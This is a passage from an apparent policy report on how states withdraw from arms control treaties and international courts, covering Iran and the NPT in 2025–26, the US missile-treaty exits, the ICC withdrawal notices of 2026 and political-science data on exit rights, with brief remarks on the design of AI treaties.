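Returning equipment is difficult in practice. A reactor that has operated for years is radioactive and can't be shipped back. The buyer has usually paid for it, and recovering it would require the consent of a government that has just broken with its suppliers. The states of most concern have also relied on equipment that no exporter could reclaim. North Korea built its plutonium reactor itself, and Iran based its first centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, on designs and parts from a Pakistani smuggling network.

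Many non-aligned states object to tighter terms for withdrawal because they regard it as a sovereign right that a review conference cannot narrow by interpretation. Some also complain that the nuclear powers want new duties for everyone else while neglecting their own duty to disarm. Supporters of tighter terms could propose an amendment, but it would need a majority that includes all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA Board. It would then bind only the states that ratified it, and a government thinking of leaving would have no reason to ratify.

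### Iran, 2025 to 2026

Iran is still a party, so its case tests how useful the right to leave is to a state that hasn't used it. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further to about 90 percent. It is unclear how much survived, but the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

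Inspections partly recovered and then nearly stopped. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks. Iran and the agency had also agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Board passed a resolution on 20 November urging Iran to apply safeguards in full and account for its enriched uranium, and that Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

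By September 2026 Iran was allowing no inspections, according to the joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Later that month inspectors visited the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, the only place they inspected that quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

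The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board waited fifteen months to give Iran time to change course before voting to report it on 9 September 2026. Diplomats at the closed meeting said the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* says the remaining member of the 35-seat Board did not vote. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board last reported Iran in 2006, by a slightly larger majority.

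The referral imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China can veto any the Council considers. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Iran's legal argument is that the attacks have prevented it from performing its duties. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told reporters that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations", but that air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This resembles force majeure, a defence in international law that excuses a state while an irresistible event outside its control prevents performance. Tehran also says that attackers could use what inspectors learn to plan new strikes. Foreign ministry spokesman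 Esmaeil Baghaei said the Board had demanded compliance without acknowledging the attacks, which Tehran considers the main reason inspectors could not enter, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The IAEA has accepted part of Iran's argument. Its report of 13 November acknowledged that the attacks had "created an unprecedented situation" and suggested that Iran restore access in steps, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But the agency does not accept that the attacks released Iran from its duties. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that Iran cannot modify or suspend them on its own and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors from the damaged sites. Without access or declarations from Iran, the agency says, it cannot conclude that nobody has diverted nuclear material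 to other uses.

Iran's defence is strongest for the periods of active bombing, when sending inspectors to a target would have been reckless. It does not answer the original finding of non-compliance, which came before the first strike and concerned older sites. According to Okaz's *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية وترفض تفتيش منشآتها النووية*, Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated on 29 November that the agency has no right to demand inspections of the bombed sites unless it condemns the attacks. That condition fits badly with the defence, because a condemnation would not make a damaged building safer to enter. Iran's fear about sharing information is harder to dismiss, because an accurate report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it.

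Pressure to leave the treaty grew during the autumn. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September. In October a member of parliament's national security committee counted ten such proposals. ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی* describes a more unusual draft that an association of academics sent to parliament. Under this draft, an attack on Iran's nuclear sites would trigger withdrawal without a vote, because, its promoters argued, parliament has difficulty meeting after an attack. Such a law could settle the decision inside Iran, but Iran would still have to give formal notice three months in advance.

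On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, had said Iran might leave if military action against it resumed, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). On 23 November Baghaei said nobody had told the foreign ministry of a decision to leave. In TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*, he added that Iran remains a party and is fulfilling its obligations, a claim that the IAEA's reports contradict. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* found no sign that Iran had sent a formal notice.

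If Iran did give notice, it would have a better case under Article X than North Korea had in 1993. Military attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites are extraordinary, they concern the treaty's subject, and they plainly affect national security. The strongest reasons for staying are strategic. The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian, in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, argues that leaving to build a weapon could expose Iran to attack before it had a credible deterrent. Iran would also lose legal and diplomatic protection. Staying has so far allowed Iran to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites while keeping withdrawal as a threat. An Iranian exit would currently change little in practice for the inspectors, but the IAEA would lose its legal right to return.

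### The American exits from two missile treaties

The United States has used extraordinary-events clauses to leave two missile treaties with Moscow, both of which required six months' notice. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that hostile states and terrorists were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing missile defences. He did not accuse Russia of a breach. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but he had no procedure for contesting it.

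The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, when the notice period ended. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. On 15 June, the United States broke ground on a missile interceptor site in Alaska. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives had sued to stop the withdrawal, but a federal judge dismissed the case that December without deciding whether President Bush had needed Congress's consent.

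The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of installing forbidden launchers in Romania. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the treaty had no neutral body to decide who was right.

On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing a Russian missile. It also suspended its own obligations immediately, arguing that Russia had materially breached the treaty, and Russia then suspended the treaty as well. The six-month notice period therefore gave neither side much protection, because both claimed to be free of the ban from the start. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States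 tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

The term "extraordinary events" is broad enough that one notice relied on a general change in the threats facing the United States and the other on an alleged violation by the treaty partner. Several draft AI treaties borrow the same wording.

### Leaving the landmine convention

The 1997 convention banning antipersonnel mines does not mention supreme interests. Under Article 20, a state that wants to withdraw must give six months' notice to the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council, with a full explanation of its reasons. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

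No state left the Mine Ban Convention until 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June of that year, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines widely in Ukraine. They argued that they needed every available means of deterring an invasion. Because they were at peace, the convention's rule delaying withdrawal during armed conflict did not apply to them.

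The delay may even have encouraged these withdrawals. A government that expects a war and thinks it will want mines has to start withdrawing at least six months before the fighting begins, because it cannot complete the process once the war is under way. The clause keeps states bound by the treaty during a war, but it also gives those that fear one a reason to withdraw early.

Ukraine tried to withdraw from the convention too late, when it was already at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under Article 20 Ukraine could not leave until its war with Russia ended. In July the government told the depositary that it was suspending the convention instead. Ukraine legally remained a party but no longer treated the ban on antipersonnel mines as binding. Several parties objected that the convention has no provision for suspension and that its members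 promise never to use the mines "under any circumstances".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not delay a member's withdrawal during a war. If Iran had given notice of withdrawal when the war began on 28 February 2026, its membership and its safeguards agreement would have ended three months later, whether or not the fighting had stopped.

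## Leaving an international court and what the state still owes

When a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections of it end, and proof of earlier breaches becomes hard to obtain. A court is in a stronger legal position because its judges can finish a case without the defendant's help, and its founding treaty usually keeps a former member answerable for what it did while it belonged. Even so, several governments have argued that leaving freed them from these obligations, lost, and then ignored the judgment.

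### Leaving, withdrawing consent and staying away

A government that wants to avoid a court can leave the treaty that created it, as Burundi left the ICC in 2017. It can also stay in the treaty and withdraw only its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The United States did something similar in 2005, after losing the Avena case at the ICJ, when it left the protocol that let the Court hear disputes about consular rights but stayed in the consular treaty itself. A government can also refuse to take part in a case.

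Not appearing before the court achieves the least legally. Under Article 53 of the ICJ's statute, the state that appears can ask for judgment in its favour, though the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The absent state gives up its chance to contest the evidence and is still bound by the judgment.

Withdrawing consent to a court's jurisdiction normally affects only future cases, because courts assess their jurisdiction as of the day a case begins. Otherwise, a defendant could end any case it expected to lose. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala at the ICJ in December 1951 over its treatment of a businessman named Nottebohm. Guatemala's acceptance of jurisdiction expired the following month, and Guatemala argued that the Court had lost its power to decide. The ICJ disagreed in 1953, holding that a later lapse of consent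 could not undo jurisdiction it already had.

The rule also lets claimants file new cases before a withdrawal takes effect. In November 2012 the ICJ awarded Nicaragua a large area of the Caribbean that Colombia also claimed. Eight days later Colombia gave notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, the regional treaty under which Nicaragua had sued. Nicaragua filed two more cases during the pact's one-year notice period, one of them on the last day. Colombia argued that its notice had blocked new cases immediately. The Court rejected that argument in 2016, and in 2022 it found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights in the disputed waters.

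### The United States and Nicaragua

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in early 1984 the CIA had Nicaraguan harbours mined. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in a 1946 declaration and promised six months' notice before ending its consent. On 6 April 1984, expecting a lawsuit, Secretary of State George Shultz told the UN that the declaration would not cover disputes with Central American states for the next two years, starting immediately. Nicaragua filed its case three days later.

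The ICJ first issued provisional measures, which are temporary orders made before a court decides a case. On 10 May it told the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines. In November it ruled on jurisdiction, holding by 11 votes to 5 that the 1946 declaration still applied. The United States had promised other countries six months' warning, and it could not escape that promise by calling its letter a modification instead of a termination.

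The American lawyers had a better argument about Nicaragua's consent. Nicaragua had accepted the jurisdiction of the ICJ's predecessor in 1929 but had apparently never finished ratifying that court's statute. The majority answered that official publications had listed Nicaragua as bound for decades and that no one, including Nicaragua, had objected. Several judges found this unconvincing. The Court also found jurisdiction, by 14 votes to 2, under the disputes clause of a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries.

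The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985. In October it moved to end its 1946 declaration altogether, and this time it gave six months' notice. Its consent to the court's jurisdiction therefore ended in April 1986, but the case continued because it had begun two years earlier.

On 27 June 1986 the Court rejected the American claim of collective self-defence by 12 votes to 3. It found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting the Contras, and unlawfully used force by mining its harbours and attacking its territory. The 1946 declaration excluded some disputes under multilateral treaties, so the judges based these findings on customary law rather than the UN Charter. They ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation, with the amount to be settled later.

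A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so twice in 1986. Each time eleven members supported a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but its resolution was not binding. Congress meanwhile approved $100 million in aid for the Contras. In 1990 Nicaraguans elected a government that Washington preferred. The United States never paid compensation, and the new government dropped the claim in 1991.

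Shultz's letter failed to stop the case, but the veto protected the United States from the result. Ending the 1946 declaration has been more useful to Washington in the long run. The United States has not renewed the declaration, so other states can now sue it at the ICJ only under a specific treaty or with its agreement.

### The African Court and Peru

Two regional human rights courts have disagreed about whether a state may withdraw its consent to a court's jurisdiction while staying in the treaty. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, based in Tanzania, can hear complaints from individuals and most private organisations only if the state has made a separate declaration accepting such complaints. Twelve states had made one by the end of 2021. At least five of them have withdrawn it: Rwanda in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in 2025.

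Rwanda withdrew its declaration shortly before the court was due to hear a case brought by Victoire Ingabire, an imprisoned opposition leader. The court's protocol has no rule on withdrawing a declaration. In June 2016 the judges reasoned that a state free to make the declaration was also free to withdraw it. However, they required a year's notice, partly by analogy with Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, and kept the cases already before them. Rwanda refused to take further part. In 2017 the court found that Rwanda had violated Ingabire's rights to a defence and to free expression.

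On 22 April 2020 the African Court ordered Côte d'Ivoire to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who planned to run for president. The government announced its withdrawal six days later, accusing the court of interfering with the country's sovereignty.

All five states remain parties to the protocol, so another state or the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights can still take them to court. But individuals bring nearly all cases, so a government can avoid most future ones without the embarrassment of leaving the treaty.

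Peru tried the same thing in the Americas and failed. In May 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered a new trial for four Chileans whom Peruvian military judges had convicted of treason. President Alberto Fujimori's government refused, and in July it withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction "with immediate effect". Two politically awkward cases were pending, one about three constitutional judges dismissed after they opposed a third term for Fujimori, and the other about a television owner who lost his Peruvian citizenship after his station criticised the government.

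On 24 September 1999 the Inter-American Court ruled that Peru's withdrawal from its jurisdiction was invalid. The American Convention on Human Rights lets a state accept the court's jurisdiction for a fixed period, but has no provision for cancelling an unlimited acceptance such as Peru's. The judges concluded that Peru could end the court's jurisdiction only by leaving the whole convention, which takes a year. They added that even if a separate withdrawal were possible, it could not take effect at once.

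The African judges borrowed the one-year period from this ruling but treated their own court's declaration as a separate, optional act. Neither treaty addressed the point directly, so negotiators who want a court to keep its jurisdiction would do better to write the rule into the treaty.

Peru's government returned the court's papers and kept to its position until Fujimori fell in November 2000. His successors cancelled the withdrawal in January 2001, and within weeks the court ruled against Peru in both cases. The earlier ruling had kept the cases open until Peru had a government willing to cooperate.

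### Russia after its expulsion from the Council of Europe

Russia was expelled from the European human rights system. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, suspended Russia the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 15 March Russia announced that it was withdrawing. Under the organisation's rules, the withdrawal would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the other members expelled Russia on 16 March.

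The European Court of Human Rights decided that Russia remained a party to the European Convention on Human Rights for six more months, until 16 September 2022, the same period the convention sets for a state that withdraws. The court can still hear cases about anything Russia did up to that date, even if it rules years later. About 17,450 applications against Russia were pending when it ceased to be a party.

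In June 2022, Russia enacted laws that forbid its authorities to carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that became final after 15 March that year. It also stopped answering the court's letters. The court continued without it, and in July 2025 found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. Russia is still obliged to carry out such rulings despite having left the Council of Europe. The Council's member governments monitor whether it does, but they have already used their heaviest penalty, which is expulsion.

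### Article 127 and the first exits from the ICC

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its member states do not stand trial, but they must arrest suspects and hand over evidence. A state can leave under Article 127 of the Rome Statute by notifying the UN Secretary-General in writing. It remains a member for one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, or longer if the notice names a later date.

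Under the article, a state that leaves must still pay its debts and meet other duties that arose during its membership. It must also keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect, if it had a duty to cooperate with them. Its exit does not affect any matter that was "already under consideration by the Court" on that date.

Burundi was the first state to test these rules. In April 2016 the ICC's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, an early review of whether to investigate, into killings and torture by Burundi's security forces. Burundi gave notice of withdrawal on 27 October 2016. The judges authorised a full investigation on 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect, and kept their decision secret for two weeks to protect victims and witnesses. Burundi therefore still had a duty to cooperate, but its government refused.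 By early 2025 the court had announced no arrest warrants.

The Philippines was a harder case because the judges did not authorise an investigation until after the country had left the court. The prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs" in February 2018. Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. The judges authorised the investigation in September 2021.

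The ICC could still act only if a preliminary examination counts as a matter under consideration by the court. Duterte's lawyers argued that it does not, because it is the prosecutor's preparatory work and involves no judge. Two of five appeals judges had taken a similar view in 2023, when the majority declined to rule on it because the Philippines had not raised it properly. In October 2025 a lower chamber rejected the defence argument. Its reading seems better for preventing evasion, since a government could otherwise escape by withdrawing as soon as a prosecutor took an interest, but the clause's wording leaves room for doubt. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need to specify whether an inspector's first inquiry into a training run is enough to keep the case open after a state withdraws.

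Politics in Manila did as much as Article 127 to bring Duterte to The Hague. The investigation began after the Philippines had left the court, so the article's clause on cooperation gave only weak support to a duty to arrest him. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had long said that the country would not help the court. After the Marcos and Duterte families fell out, Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 on a request sent through Interpol, and the government flew him to the Netherlands the same day. A 2009 Philippine law on international crimes, still in force after the exit, allows the country to surrender suspects to an international court.

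Duterte's ICC trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty to all charges, according to AFP's *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026). HeadTopics' *Duterte Trial Opens at ICC Over Deadly Drug War Killings* (2026) reports that the alleged crimes took place between November 2011 and March 2019. The Philippines joined the court in the first of those months and left in the last. Leaving protected Duterte from ICC charges over killings in the country after March 2019.

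Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC never took effect. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government announced it in April 2025, while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an ICC arrest warrant. Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June, to take effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025). After a change of government, the new parliament voted 133 to 37 on 27 May 2026 to stay, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court* (2026). Hungary took back its notice on 29 May, four days before the deadline, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026). Article 127 has no rule about taking back a notice, but Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows it, and the Secretary-General recorded Hungary's reversal without difficulty. Gambia and South Africa had also taken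 back their notices in 2017.

### The notices of 2026

As of early December 2026, only Burundi and the Philippines had completed an exit, but seven other states had given notice. The one-year notice period legally begins only when the Secretary-General receives the notice, though news reports often date a departure from the day a government announces it.

| State | Announcement or first public step | Formal notice | Membership ends |
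|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 22 September 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 22 September 2025 | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Mali | 22 September 2025 | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 2025 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |
| Nauru | Second half of 2026 | By November 2026 | 2027 |
| Tajikistan | October 2026, parliament's approval | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

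The military governments of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali declared in September 2025 that they were leaving "with immediate effect". FIDH's *Sahel states' International Criminal Court withdrawal* (2025) pointed out that Article 127 does not allow this. The three states gave formal notice nine months later, between 18 and 24 June 2026, according to Amnesty International (2026). Because withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, all three will have remained members for about 21 months after claiming to have left.

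The three governments complain that the court is selective. The United Nations' *Burkina Faso* (2026) reproduces that country's notice in translation, which calls the court "a selective and politicized tool". All three also have reason to fear its scrutiny. The ICC has investigated crimes in Mali since 2013 and convicted two people. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses government forces and their allies in the three countries of mass killings of civilians. The Mali investigation began long before Mali gave notice, so Mali must keep cooperating with it after June 2027.

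Venezuela is also withdrawing from the International Criminal Court while an investigation continues. *Venezuela to withdraw from International Criminal Court* (2026) describes the investigation, which covers crackdowns on protesters since 2014. The court closed its Caracas office, citing fruitless talks with the government, and in December 2025 parliament took steps to repeal the Rome Statute. The acting government gave formal notice of withdrawal in July 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026).

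Four countries, including Nauru (which now calls itself Naoero), have begun to leave the International Criminal Court since the United States urged members to do so in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). The court's 125 members still include all seven departing states. If all seven leave as planned and no state joins, membership will fall to 118 by the end of 2027.

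### The American campaign against the court

The United States has never been a member of the ICC, but Americans can still face charges there because the court has jurisdiction over crimes on a member's territory whatever the suspect's nationality. When a member leaves, the court loses jurisdiction over what American soldiers or officials later do in that country, unless the Security Council refers the matter. The US government also objects to the warrants for Netanyahu and a former Israeli defence minister.

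President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, and his administration then applied them to individual judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle what he called the court's threat to American sovereignty. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that Rubio promised to press member states to withdraw and to sanction organisations that work with the court.

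The evidence that this pressure caused an exit is strongest for Chad. Its foreign minister said that an American official had asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad gave notice four days later. Chad's official reasons, which the depositary published in the United Nations' *Chad* (2026), do not mention the United States. Chad complained that nine of the court's thirteen investigations, and the cases of six of its seven detainees, concerned African countries. African members have long made this complaint, though many of the early investigations followed requests from African governments. The grievance may explain why Chad was receptive to the American request, but not why it gave notice that week.

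The campaign cannot have caused the Sahel governments' original decision, which they announced ten months before Rubio's speech. Venezuela's plan also dates from 2025, although Venezuela gave notice during US-backed talks. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) says that not all seven withdrawals can be linked to American pressure.

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the entire court. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) explains that temporary licences let many payments and services, including members' contributions and staff salaries, continue until 7 April 2027. The US government described this period as a chance for members to propose a solution, but Human Rights Watch, which is suing to overturn the sanctions, calls it an ultimatum. Some members have reportedly considered ending the court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states or exempting heads of state. Either change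 could protect Netanyahu and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, as well as Americans.

The sanctions have already disrupted the court's work. Associated Press' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* describes delayed compensation for victims and a medical project set back by more than a year after a partner organisation pulled out. The members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, where it opened on 30 November with governments divided over whether to offer concessions. Besides members leaving on their own, a powerful state that never joined can also threaten an overseer by trying to cut off its money and persuade its members to leave.

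### Tajikistan and the warrant for Putin

The ICC has no police, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects in their countries. If a member does not carry out a request for arrest, the judges can formally find that it failed to cooperate and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the meeting of all members. They made such findings against Chad in 2011 and South Africa in 2017 for failing to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, although they did not refer South Africa to the Assembly. They made similar findings against Mongolia in 2024 for failing to arrest Putin and Hungary in 2025 for failing to arrest Netanyahu. None of these findings led to the suspect's arrest.

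The court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia. In October 2025 he visited Tajikistan, a member since the court began. HotNews.ro's *Curtea Penală Internațională intervine în timpul vizitei lui Vladimir Putin* reports that the president of the Assembly had written to remind the government of its duty to arrest him. Tajikistan did not arrest him, and its president received him with ceremony.

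Tajikistan later argued that Russia is not a party to the Rome Statute and has not waived its president's immunity, according to ZMINA's *International Criminal Court declares Tajikistan’s failure to execute arrest warrant for Putin* (2026). It also relied on a regional agreement on protecting visiting officials. The ICC's judges have repeatedly rejected the immunity argument, most fully in a 2019 appeal by Jordan over al-Bashir. On 19 March 2026 the court found that Tajikistan had breached its obligations and referred it to the Assembly, as Trend (2026) reports.

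Parliament approved withdrawal in October, and Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November. Putin was in the country again that day, and again the authorities did not arrest him. No public document establishes that the March ruling drove Tajikistan out, though the order of events suggests it. Neither the depositary's notice nor the official statements that followed give the dispute as the reason (Libnanews, 2026). In its 2016 notice, by contrast, South Africa openly complained about how the court had interpreted the duty to arrest.

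Other motives are plausible. The Insider's *Tajikistan moves to withdraw from International Criminal Court after Putin’s visit* (2026) reports that the deputy foreign minister, Idibek Kalandar, complained around the time of parliament's vote that the court had become politicised. In the same article, the human rights advocate Leila Nazgul Seiitbek argues that President Emomali Rahmon chose his Russian patron over the treaty, and that he may also fear investigations of his officials over a 2022 border conflict with Kyrgyzstan and the suppression of protests in eastern Tajikistan. The American campaign was also under way.

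Seiitbek urges victims to send evidence to the prosecutor before November 2027, which is sensible advice after the Philippine case. If the prosecutor opens a preliminary examination before Tajikistan's withdrawal takes effect, later investigators will have a much firmer claim to jurisdiction over crimes committed while it was a member.

Withdrawal does little to end Tajikistan's duty to arrest Putin under the warrant against him. Tajikistan must arrest him if he returns before 20 November 2027. The duty probably continues after that date, because the Ukraine proceedings began while Tajikistan was a member and Article 127 preserves the duty to cooperate in such cases.

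## Whether a right to leave weakens a treaty

The United States lawfully left two missile treaties, and Burundi the ICC, because each treaty had a withdrawal clause. People disagree about whether negotiators should include such clauses. Some of that disagreement can be tested, because political scientists have counted treaty exits over more than a century.

### Two arguments about exit

The argument against an exit right is that it makes a state's promises less credible. If a state can leave on six months' notice, its partners can rely on its legal promise for only six months at a time. Beyond that, they depend on its interest in staying. Partners who know this will avoid sacrifices that are worthwhile only if the treaty lasts, such as destroying weapons or closing factories. Those who make them anyway become vulnerable, because they can't easily get back what they gave up. A member whose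 departure would waste those sacrifices can threaten to leave unless the others pay it more or relax its duties, which economists call hold-up. If the threat works, other members have a reason to try it, and the treaty may lose much of its content before anyone leaves.

Richard Bilder, an American international lawyer, made the opposite case in a 1981 book on the risks of international agreements. Helfer developed it further, as did Koremenos and Nau in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). They treat the exit right as insurance. A government negotiating a treaty cannot know how burdensome it will be in twenty years, or whether the other members will comply. If it could never leave, a cautious government would have to treat a bad outcome as permanent, so it would stay out or insist on weak duties. An exit right limits the possible loss, so more states should join and accept stricter duties. The notice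 period protects the other members from a sudden, opportunistic exit.

Both arguments can be true of the same treaty. An exit right might bring in twenty more members and also let one of them extort concessions by threatening to leave.

### Who needs the insurance

*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, turns the insurance argument into a formal model. Two groups of states set up an organisation. The "core" has enough votes to change policy later, and the "weak" can be outvoted. A rich country can be weak in this sense if its preferences are unusual.

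After the organisation starts work, the core can shift benefits from the weak to itself. It will take as much as it can without driving them out. How much that is depends on three quantities:

- *θ*, the benefit the weak get from the original bargain;
- *w*, the cost to them of walking out without a legal right to leave;
- *γ*, what they gain at the core's expense by leaving while the core stays bound.

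If the weak have neither a veto nor an exit right, they will accept losses of up to *θ* + *w* − *γ*. With a free exit right, they will accept losses only up to *θ* − *γ*. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original bargain is worth 10 to the weak and 20 to the core, *w* is 4 and *γ* is 1.

| Rule | Core takes | Weak end with | Core ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto and no exit right | 13 | −3 | 33 |
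| Exit right | 9 | 1 | 29 |
| Veto | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The weak can foresee that they would end up with −3 in an organisation without a veto or an exit right, so they refuse to join one, and the core never gets its 33. The core therefore offers an exit right, which gives it more than a veto would, and nobody in this example ever leaves.

The result changes if *γ* is larger than *θ*, meaning that a state gains more by leaving while the others stay bound than it gains from the treaty. A state with a free exit right would then leave, and the model's core would not offer that right.

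Real organisations fit the basic pattern, with exit rights more common where a state can be outvoted. Among 264 organisations founded since 1944, Daßler and colleagues found withdrawal clauses in 39 of the 94 that decide unanimously, 70 of the 122 that decide by majority, and 37 of the 48 that give some members more votes than others. Daßler and colleagues do not claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since negotiators settle both at once. They also cite the eastern European states about to join the European Union in 2004, which successfully pressed for a right to leave because the EU had given up many national vetoes.

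### How often states leave

The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, and find no recent increase. About half of the states that left an organisation later rejoined it. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and its third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026.

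The dataset covers a standard academic list of 534 organisations, each with at least three member states, a founding treaty and its own secretariat. Reports of exits came from a news database, and archives, websites and enquiries to staff filled the gaps. Of the 488 exits found, 101 were suspensions, in which the other members removed a state, often after a coup. The other 387 were voluntary withdrawals from only 90 organisations, so more than four in five organisations had never had a member withdraw.

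The list leaves out many of the exits that matter most to arms control. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that they exclude treaties without a permanent headquarters, such as New START, as well as the Paris Agreement and informal groups such as the G7. The two missile treaties that the United States left would not qualify either. A state that stays in an organisation but withdraws its acceptance of a court's jurisdiction, as Rwanda did, also does not count. The list may also miss some early exits from obscure bodies because it relies on news reports.

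States also rarely leave multilateral treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses the UN's treaty register, which covers agreements with and without an associated organisation. Between 1945 and 2010, the register recorded 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 572 cases in which a state left while others remained bound. That is fewer than eight exits per thousand ratifications. The register does not record states that stop complying without giving notice.

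These low rates are evidence against the fear that states with an exit right will use it freely. They are weaker evidence on whether the right changes how members behave. Daßler and colleagues warn against inferring that an unused exit clause has no effect, because a majority may restrain itself to keep a member from leaving. Exit rates can also miss hold-up, because a member that gets what it wants by threatening to leave has no need to go.

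### What a threat to leave can obtain

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. That figure is only partly reassuring, because it includes both failed bluffs and threats that got the government what it wanted.

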